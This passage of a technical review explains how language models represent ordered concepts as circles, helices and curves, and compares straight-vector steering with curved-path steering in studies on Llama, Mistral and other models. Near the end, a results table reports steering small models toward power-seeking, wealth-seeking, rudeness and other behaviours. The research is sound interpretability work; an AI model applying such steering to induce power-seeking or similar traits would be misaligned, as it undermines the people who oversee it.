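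The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the gradation came from the steering strengths Cho chose. Cho steered pairs with strong human implicatures more strongly, and they moved further, as they would have even if the models had no information about grades. The overall shift was also nearly guaranteed, since adding a vector that points towards "not all" makes almost any activation more similar to "not all". Cho applied the vector to stored activations and didn't pass the result through the rest of the model, so the experiment doesn't show how the model's output changes with steering strength.

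A researcher could run a better test with the same materials by applying the same series of strengths to every pair while the model runs. The test would record the strength at which each sentence's interpretation switches from "possibly all" to "not all". If steering strength tracks meaning, "some" should switch at a lower strength than "warm", even though the procedure includes no information about which implicature is stronger.

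## Concepts represented as circles, curves and magnitudes

A test of whether steering strength matches degrees of meaning assumes that the concept has a scale. The days of the week have no such scale, because Tuesday isn't a stronger version of Monday and the sequence starts again after Sunday. Some language models represent the days as a circle, and numbers and other ordered quantities as curves. A single direction describes such a concept only in part, however carefully researchers estimate it.

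### What makes a concept multi-dimensional

Any two unrelated concepts take up two dimensions between them, so a useful definition has to rule out such pairs. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, start from a function $f$ that assigns $d$ numbers to every input on which the concept is active. The concept is reducible if some rotation and shift splits these coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. One condition is statistical independence:

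$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

The latitude and longitude of places might meet it, in which case a map would count as two one-dimensional concepts. The other condition is that the inputs fall into two non-overlapping sets, and $b$ is always zero on one of them:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b)$$

Here $w$ is the share of inputs in that set, $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, and $q$ describes the remaining inputs. Dog breeds would meet this condition if each breed had its own direction and only one breed was active at a time.

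A concept is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. A continuous circle is irreducible for two reasons. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, so the coordinates aren't independent. A straight line also crosses the circle at no more than two points.

Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a concept comes to being reducible. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, and it is zero if the parts are independent. Their mixture index is the largest share of inputs that lie close to a single line (or, in more dimensions, a single flat surface):

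$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

A high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$ suggest an irreducible concept. Both indices are purely statistical, so they can't show whether the model uses the concept as a unit.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible concepts with sparse autoencoders. Two entries could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most points on it, and autoencoder training penalises active entries. Training therefore tends to produce many entries around the circle, with neighbouring ones pointing in similar directions. So the researchers grouped entries with high cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and checked the results for irreducible shapes.

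Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score that combines the two indices. Each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Seven separate points are a weaker example of an irreducible concept than a continuous circle, but Mistral seems to represent times between the days as well. Its representation of "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday than its representation of "Monday" was, and "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday.

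To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing, so having a circle is evidently not enough for a model to calculate with it.

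In Mistral and Llama, they then took the five main directions of variation and fitted a plane within them in which the days lie on a circle. At the word "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all questions, so that only the position on the circle still identified a day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a question about the other day.

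Fitting a circle to seven points in five dimensions is easy because the plane can be chosen so freely. The plane that the autoencoder had already identified at layer 8 of Mistral provides better evidence. Moving activations within that plane put the new answer ahead by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked (2.32 logits), while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

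These interventions show that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that the model adds days by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works differently. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the August question into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model forms the sum at layer 18 on the last token, but a probe can't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. So in this model, the circle of months supplies an input to the calculation but doesn't perform it. Feucht and colleagues didn't test Mistral, which may work differently.

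### Helices for numbers

Llama uses the same mechanism for months as for ordinary sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had studied such sums in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using numbers from 0 to 99. They model the activation for a number $a$ as a generalised helix:

$$h(a) = C \left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

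The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into activation space. The first value moves steadily along a line, and each pair of waves traces a circle once every $T$ numbers. On the circle with period 10, for example, 17 and 27 share a point because they have the same last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles. To add 8 and 5 on that circle, a model would add 288 degrees and 180 degrees to get 468. Subtracting a full turn leaves 108 degrees, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 13.

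To test the helix in GPT-J, they replaced the activation for the first number in a sum with the helix formula's value for a different number. This raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the activations' nine main directions of variation and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. Without its straight-line term, the helix still raised the logit by 6.83, so most of the effect comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

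The helix does not capture everything about numbers. The nine main directions worked better than the helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$.

Feucht and colleagues later traced the addition in Llama to 28 neurons at layer 18, which fall into separate groups for different periods. They could also change the answer by moving the activation to another number's points on these circles. For instance, setting the sum for "four months after March" to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. This steering worked across months, weekdays and hours, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. They infer from this that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation.

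### A curve for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of the variation among them takes six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which would normally suggest that the model represents line length as a direction.

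The model uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing it at one early layer, the model's predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the activation for the count in a prompt with the average activation for a different count. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

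They give two reasons why a straight line would work badly. One is that large counts would be hard to tell apart. If the count $n$ were at the point $(1, n)$, normalisation would leave only the angle, so 1 and 2 would be 18 degrees apart but 41 and 42 only 0.03 degrees apart. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the activations for large counts very long.

The model also uses a curve because it has to compare the character count with the line's width. If both were represented along a single straight line, their dot product would just be the two numbers multiplied, which keeps growing with either one. With a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of points so that the dot product peaks when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of how many characters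 still fit.

### Position stored as magnitude

The circles and curves all lie in a subspace where different points have different directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that encodes information in vector length instead of direction. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. These networks are an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector.

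The smallest networks give each token one direction and each position its own scale. Suppose there are only two tokens, $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$, and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "abb" is then

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(0,1) = (1,\; 0.11)$$

The larger coordinate identifies the first token as $a$. Subtracting that coordinate leaves $(0, 0.11)$, which identifies the second token, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer before it can decode the next.

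No linear probe can read the second token directly. The token is $b$ when the first coordinate is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01, and $a$ when it is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11. As the coordinate increases, the token changes from $b$ to $a$, back to $b$, and then to $a$ again, so no single threshold separates the two cases. The second coordinate adds no information because it always equals 1.11 minus the first.

Steering strength here also determines which token changes, rather than how much a given token changes. Adding $0.01\,(1,-1)$ to the vector for "abb" gives $(1.01, 0.10)$, which is "aba", so the third token changes. Adding ten times as much gives $(1.1, 0.01)$, which is "aab", so the second token changes instead.

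Csordás and colleagues tested three ways of replacing a token in the stored sequence. The table gives the share of attempts that produced exactly the intended sequence, by the length of the network's running vector:

| What the intervention changes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
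| The token's vector, at a scale set by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion intervention worked. Probing results at size 64 were consistent with this. Neither a linear nor an ordinary non-linear probe could decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time was 98% accurate. The onion intervention also worked on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation.

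It is unclear whether language models contain anything similar. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could, because transformers also have to fit many concepts into limited space, but the researchers didn't test any. These recurrent networks are the only example of this kind in the table of evidence in Lee and colleagues' survey.

### What counts as non-linear

Researchers disagree about whether a circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count the weekday circles as a counterexample to its strong version, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say the same of their helix. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 2022, replies that the original wording combined two claims. The first was that concepts are one-dimensional. The second, which he considers more important, was that they are linear in the mathematical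 sense, meaning that they combine by addition and become more intense as their vectors get longer.

A circle can satisfy this second claim. Each day has its own ray from the centre, distance along the ray represents intensity, and the whole circle can be added to other concepts. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and they added "One-Dimensionally" to a later version of their title to reflect this. The onion representation fails Olah's test because making a token's vector longer changes the sequence position it encodes, not the token's intensity.

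Broadening a definition after a counterexample appears makes a hypothesis weaker. In a comment under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith observes that a vaguer meaning of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis and calls this a common move. Olah's version still excludes something, since the onion contradicts it. But it offers little support for steering with a fixed vector, because in his account meaning on a circle changes with the angle, and only intensity changes along a ray. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that straight paths between weekdays cut across the circle, whereas paths along it pass through the days in order.

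"Non-linear" can mean that a concept needs more than one dimension, that a linear probe can't read it, or that no fixed vector changes it in the same way for every input. Separating these three claims resolves much of the disagreement.

| Representation | Needs more than one dimension? | Can a linear probe read it? | Can one fixed vector make the same change everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | Yes | Yes, for identifying a day | No, for "one day later" |
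| Character count | Yes | Yes | No, for "one character more" |
| Colour of an Othello disc | Yes, but reducible to ownership and turn | No | No |
| Tokens in the smallest recurrent networks | Yes | No | No |

On a weekday circle of radius 1, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for its neighbours, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly. But the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, which is nearly opposite, so adding a single fixed vector can't move every day to the next. Adding a vector towards Friday can still move most activations closer to Friday, so a fixed vector may be adequate for choosing a particular day.

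Curvature isn't the only obstacle to control by a fixed vector, as the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found show.

### Where the shapes come from

GPT-2 represents the months as a circle but can't use it to calculate, which suggests that the circle arises from something other than arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the circle to how often words appear near each other. In Wikipedia, the chance that two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so it is about the same for January and February as for July and August.

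Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Simple word-vector models learn vectors whose dot products reflect how much more often than chance two words occur together. Suppose these dot products should be 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The following vectors fit exactly:

$$\text{spring} = (1,1,0), \quad \text{summer} = (1,0,1), \quad \text{autumn} = (1,-1,0), \quad \text{winter} = (1,0,-1)$$

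Subtracting their average, $(1,0,0)$, leaves four points on a circle in the right order. With twelve months, the same symmetry gives each month $i$ the coordinates

$$\big(a_1 \cos\theta_i,\; a_1 \sin\theta_i,\; a_2 \cos 2\theta_i,\; a_2 \sin 2\theta_i,\; \dots\big), \qquad \theta_i = \frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

The amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ decrease, so the two main directions show a plain circle and the later ones add ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive an open, rippled curve. They also explain why linear probes can recover positions on such curves. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight ramp, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more waves.

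The month vectors still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. The proofs apply only to simple word-vector models, although the predicted shapes also appear in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, where cyclic symmetry is the case that produces circles.

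Whether concepts form a circle also depends partly on how many dimensions are available. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. When the autoencoders had few dimensions, the months formed a circle, which let related words help to reconstruct each other. With more dimensions, the months' directions became almost perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

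Prieto and colleagues also show that a circle or map can arise without any correlation in the data, if the network's calculation requires the underlying values. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe predicted the locations of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions left accuracy at 93%, and removing them reduced it to 22%.

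The shape alone is therefore not enough to determine its origin. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) applies the symmetry argument to numbers but assumes the symmetry instead of proving that the data or the task produces it.

### From weekdays to honesty

Most of the counterexamples to linear representation that Lee and colleagues list for transformers involve things with a known order, such as weekdays, months, numbers and the elements of the periodic table. The linear representations they list include honesty, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, which are closer to the behaviours people usually want to steer.

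The division between ordered concepts and traits may partly reflect where researchers have looked. Researchers can easily check for a circle of months because they already know the order. Gurnee and colleagues note that their geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts without a known scale. The autoencoder search by Engels and colleagues didn't need a known scale, but it found few multi-dimensional concepts that they could interpret. They can't tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

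Experiments on traits also tend to use a design that can't reveal a curve. Comparing only honest and dishonest examples, for instance, gives two averages, and two points always lie on a straight line. A probe can also work well when the representation is curved, as it does for character counts.

The theory of Karkada and colleagues suggests what a curved trait might look like. It covers continuous scales with two ends. A trait that comes in degrees could be such a scale, though nobody has shown that the theory's symmetry assumption holds for honesty. The projection onto the main direction of variation would then follow a sine wave that rises along most of the scale and turns back near the end. With coordinates from −1 to 1 and co-occurrence that decays over a distance of 1, the projection peaks at coordinate 0.77 and is about 10% lower at the extreme. The strongest examples of the trait would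 therefore project slightly less far than fairly strong ones, though a probe that used more dimensions could still rank them correctly.

Testing whether a model represents honesty as a single direction would require texts at several levels of honesty, from an outright lie through a misleading half-truth to full candour, all with the same topic and style. If the average activations for those levels lay in order along a line, that would be much stronger evidence for a single direction than a comparison of only two groups.

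## What happens when a straight vector meets a curved representation

No fixed vector can move every day on the weekday circle to the next day, because each step points in a different direction.

### "One day later" as a vector

Suppose the circle has its centre at zero and a radius of 1, with Monday at 0°. Each day is 51.4° further round, which puts Tuesday at 51.4°, Wednesday at 102.9° and Thursday at 154.3°. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is

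$$v = (0.62,\; 0.78) - (1,\; 0) = (-0.38,\; 0.78)$$

and it points at 115.7°. If $v$ meant "one day later", adding it $\alpha$ times to Monday would move the activation $\alpha$ days round the circle. It does so only at first:

| $\alpha$ | Intended day | Angle reached | Distance from centre | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday | 51.4° | 1.0 | Tuesday |
| 2 | Wednesday | 81.0° | 1.6 | Wednesday |
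| 3 | Thursday | 93.2° | 2.3 | Wednesday |
| 5 | Saturday | 102.7° | 4.0 | Wednesday |
| 10 | Thursday | 109.5° | 8.3 | Wednesday |

The angle never passes 115.7°, however large $\alpha$ becomes. That limit lies between Wednesday and Thursday, closer to Wednesday. Almost all of the extra strength moves the activation away from the circle.

The effect also depends on the starting day. Adding $v$ to Thursday gives an angle of 136.4°, which is 17.9° back towards Wednesday. Adding it to Friday gives 164.8°, where the nearest day is Thursday. In an experiment, these inputs would look like anti-steerable examples, although the vector contains no confound or noise. Averaging the steps from all seven days wouldn't help, because they add up to zero.

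A rotation does what the vector can't. If $c$ is the centre of the circle and $R$ turns the plane by 51.4°, then

$$h \leftarrow c + R\,(h - c)$$

moves every day to the next one, and seven applications return the activation to where it began.

Steering in a straight line can cause problems even when the target is a particular day. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is at $(0.05, 0.22)$, only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Its angle is 77.1°, correctly midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but an activation so near the centre hardly favours any day. Suppose each day's logit is ten times the projection onto that day's direction, and all other words together count as one token with a logit of 5. The other words then get 89% of the probability at this midpoint, compared with about 1% at the same angle on the circle. The model's final rescaling step doesn't correct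 this, because the activation contains much besides the day, so its total length barely changes.

In this example, Tuesday and Wednesday are still the most likely days at the midpoint. Real weekday circles aren't perfectly flat, though, and Karkada and colleagues predict a smaller second wave that goes round twice per week. Let its amplitude be $a$, relative to 1 for the main circle. The midpoint's dot product with any day is the average of Monday's and Thursday's dot products with that day, which gives

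$$\text{Monday or Thursday: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 1.62\,a^2), \qquad \text{Tuesday or Wednesday: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 - 1.12\,a^2)$$

When $a$ exceeds about a third, the most likely day jumps from Monday to Thursday as the activation moves along the line, skipping Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Paths along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and people's ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and changed the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32.

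To fit a curve, they first reduced the activations to their 64 main directions of variation. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day, month, letter or age. They connected these points with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. The curve was a closed loop for days and months, and had two ends for letters and ages. The spline is a function $s(u)$ that maps a position $u$ along the curve to an activation.

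If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the averages for the starting and target values, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their positions on the curve, the two paths are

$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Both formulas interpolate. The straight one averages the activations, and the curved one averages the positions and then looks up the activation.

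Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points along each path in turn and recorded the model's probabilities for the possible answers. On the curved path, probability moved steadily from one value to its neighbour. On the straight path, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

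To quantify this, they fitted a second curve through the model's average answer distributions without steering. They measured how far a steered distribution $p$ deviates from the nearest distribution $q$ on that curve as $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero if the two are identical. The table gives the sum of these deviations over the 50 points. Its last two columns are for a reverse test, described below.

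| Task | Prompts | Deviation, straight path | Deviation, curved path | Fit to the curve ($R^2$), straight line | Fit to the curve ($R^2$), path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The straight path deviated 2.6 to 3 times as much as the curved path. For weekdays, both deviations are small. The straight path averages 0.019 per point, which corresponds to an overlap $\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$ of about 0.98, where 1 means identical distributions. The curved path reaches 0.99. For ages, the overlap is about 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curved path, so the straight path produces clearly unnatural answers.

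The curved path also benefits from passing through the average activation for every value in between. This has little to do with curvature, and it helps explain why the outputs at those points look natural. A fairer comparison would use a chain of straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the flat circle, such a chain stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre. If it did as well as the spline, the benefit would come from knowing the intermediate values, and the smooth curve between them would add nothing.

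The reverse test avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues picked 20 distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and had no access to the fitted activation curve, yet the activations it found were much closer to that curve than the line was. This suggests that the bend matters for the outputs.

The fit is far from perfect, especially for ages, and the scoring method is generous. It counts only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so the optimised path could deviate in other directions without lowering its $R^2$. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also had to penalise activations whose lengths strayed from those of the endpoints. Without the penalty, the search risked finding very long activations that produced the same answers, so the outputs alone don't determine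 a single path.

Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.89 or higher with distances along the output curve in all four tasks, and at 0.999 for letters and ages. This is weak evidence that the curves have similar shapes. On any ordered sequence with fairly even spacing, distance along the curve mostly reflects the number of steps between two values, so distances along two such curves will correlate closely even if their shapes have nothing else in common. The correlations for straight-line distances, which fell as low as 0.36 for ages, do show that the activation curve bends strongly.

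The approach also extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid whose squares had arbitrary names, so it had to learn the layout from the prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted row or column and barely affected the other. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the straight path produced frames with blurred or ambiguously placed cars, then a sudden jump to the target. These frames are better evidence than the distance measurements, because the researchers computed the "output" distribution from distances between activations.

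### An unequal comparison

In the language experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the part inside the 64-dimensional subspace and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. The straight path may therefore have done worse partly because it erased more information about the prompt.

The unequal replacement can hardly matter for two of the tasks. The 49 weekday activations lie in a flat space of at most 48 dimensions, so the fitted subspace contains all of them and leaves nothing outside it to preserve. The same is true of the 48 letter prompts. A little may remain outside with the 84 month prompts, and possibly much more with the 909 age prompts. If the unequal replacement caused the curved path's advantage, that advantage should be larger for ages than for weekdays, but it is slightly smaller (2.6 against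 2.7).

A direct check gives a less comfortable answer. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and replaced only the 64-dimensional part on both paths. The advantage of the curve disappeared:

| Task | Deviation, straight | Deviation, curved | Probability of the target at the end of either path |
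|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 4.9% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 12.8% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 6.0% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 13.8% |

This doesn't refute the earlier result. The last column shows that neither path moved the model far towards the target, so the choice of path couldn't matter much. The setups also differ, because Oozeer and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts per task, including 21 paraphrases of each weekday question, so their 64 dimensions left more of each activation in place.

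Oozeer and colleagues also tested their own path. They trained a network to place activations close together if they lead to similar answers, then looked for the shortest path under that measure of distance. Following this path raised the target's final probability to 20% for weekdays and 78% for ages. The path's deviation was 12 times lower than the other paths' for weekdays but almost three times higher than the straight path's for ages, where it passed through only 14% of the ages in between. A path can evidently reach the target without taking a natural route. However, the method replaces the entire activation, which the researchers acknowledge accounts for part of its stronger effect.

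An experiment with equal replacement and paths that reach the target would show whether the advantage comes from the route. The original comparison nearly meets both conditions for weekdays and letters, so the route probably does explain the advantage there.

### Steering a belief about an average

In the weekday experiments, steering along a straight path made the model give the wrong day or no day. It can also change a property that nobody meant to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, including its mean and spread.

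With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. Sarfati and colleagues subtracted the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for a mean of 700. Adding half of this vector to activations for 300 should produce a mean of 500. But when the steered predictions reached a mean of 500, they had also become much wider. Steering along a spline through the averages shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

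The widening doesn't follow from the softmax. These are last-layer activations, so only the final rescaling and the softmax come after them. Apart from the rescaling, the midpoint of two activations averages their log-probabilities. For two exact normal distributions with the same spread, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{(x-300)^2}{2 \cdot 100^2} - \frac{(x-700)^2}{2 \cdot 100^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2 \cdot 100^2} + \text{constant}$$

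which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a spread of exactly 100. The rescaling makes things no worse. The midpoint of two equally long activations is shorter than either, so dividing by its length enlarges all the logits, which narrows the distribution.

The most likely explanation is that the model's distributions aren't exactly normal far from the mean. In a true normal distribution centred on 300, the log-probability of 700 would be 8 below the peak. Suppose that in the model's distributions, a number's log-probability never falls more than 5 below the peak. The averaged distribution is then nearly flat between 300 and 700, with a spread of about 220. Sarfati and colleagues don't test this, but it would mean the curve matters because of small probabilities that are hard to see in a plot.

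The wide predictions may also be natural for this model. The researchers gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to shrink back. So this model produces a wide distribution when the evidence is mixed. The straight path leaves the set of activations with a spread of 100, but it may stay within those the model can reach on its own.

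Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a classifier with one weight vector for each mean from 300 to 700. It identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. Neighbouring weight vectors pointed in similar directions, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked poorly on distant pairs. Steering in a straight line from the "300" weights towards the "700" weights again distorted the distribution. Following a curve through the weight vectors preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

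### Curveball steering

Days, ages and means have known values, so a curve can be fitted through them. For traits, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *Curveball Steering* that needs only the usual positive and negative examples.

It relies on kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the main directions of variation in a set of points. The kernel version does the same after expanding each point into a longer list that includes squares and products of its coordinates. In two dimensions, for instance, the kernel $(x \cdot y + 1)^2$ equals the dot product of two lists of the form

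$$\big(1,\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1,\; \sqrt{2}\,x_2,\; x_1^2,\; x_2^2,\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1 x_2\big)$$

so a computer can work with the long lists without writing them out. A straight line in the expanded space usually corresponds to a curve in the original one. Raising $x_1^2$ in equal steps from 1 to 2 to 3, for example, moves $x_1$ from 1 to 1.41 to 1.73.

The method, which the researchers call Curveball steering, then works as follows:

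1. Run the model on positive and negative examples and find the 20 main directions of their activations in the expanded space. Call the map into these 20 coordinates $\phi$.
2. Average the coordinates of each group and take the difference. Scale it to length 1 to get $\hat z$.
3. For each new token, compute $\phi(h)$, add $\alpha \hat z$, and map the result back to an ordinary activation.
4. Add back whatever part of $h$ the 20 coordinates failed to capture.

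In one line, with $\phi^{-1}$ for the approximate way back,

$$h \leftarrow h + \Big[\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) + \alpha \hat z\big) - \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is a steering vector whose length and direction depend on $h$. If the kernel is linear, this vector is the same for every input. Curveball is therefore one of the methods that adapt steering to the prompt, and it might improve on a fixed vector even where the representation isn't curved.

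Raval and colleagues compared it with difference-in-means steering in two small models. For four behaviours, they used multiple-choice questions and measured the largest increase in the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. For four traits, a judge model scored written responses from 0 to 100.

| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
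|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement (judge) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour (judge) | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness (judge) | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness (judge) | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On written responses it won three, tied one and lost four, including a large loss on rudeness in Llama. The paper's phrase "consistent improvements" is accurate only for the multiple-choice results.

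The largest gain, on corrigibility in Phi, may have arisen because the straight vectors were too short for the multiple-choice test. Straight steering had almost no effect on any multiple-choice behaviour in that model, yet it worked well on all four written traits. A strength of 10 means 10 units in activation space for the straight method but 10 units in the expanded coordinates for Curveball, which can move the activation much further. Comparing the methods when both move the activation the same distance would show whether the curved path itself causes the gain. The judge's score also measures only how strongly a response shows the trait, not whether it still makes sense.

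Raval and colleagues suggest that Curveball's gains may come from fitting the size of the push to each input, which doesn't require curvature. In Llama, they checked whether Curveball moves an activation further when its negative example is further from the matching positive one. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball did better, −0.42 for corrigibility, on which it did worse, and close to zero for the written traits. Eight concepts in one model are too few to be sure of this explanation.

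To isolate the effect of curvature, the researchers generated two groups of artificial points on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. The sphere's radius was $10/\kappa$, so a higher $\kappa$ meant more curvature. Straight steering and Curveball performed alike at low curvature. Above a $\kappa$ of about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data, while Curveball kept them near it, with up to three times less deviation. Curveball got at least as close to the target group as straight steering in 72.9% of all settings.

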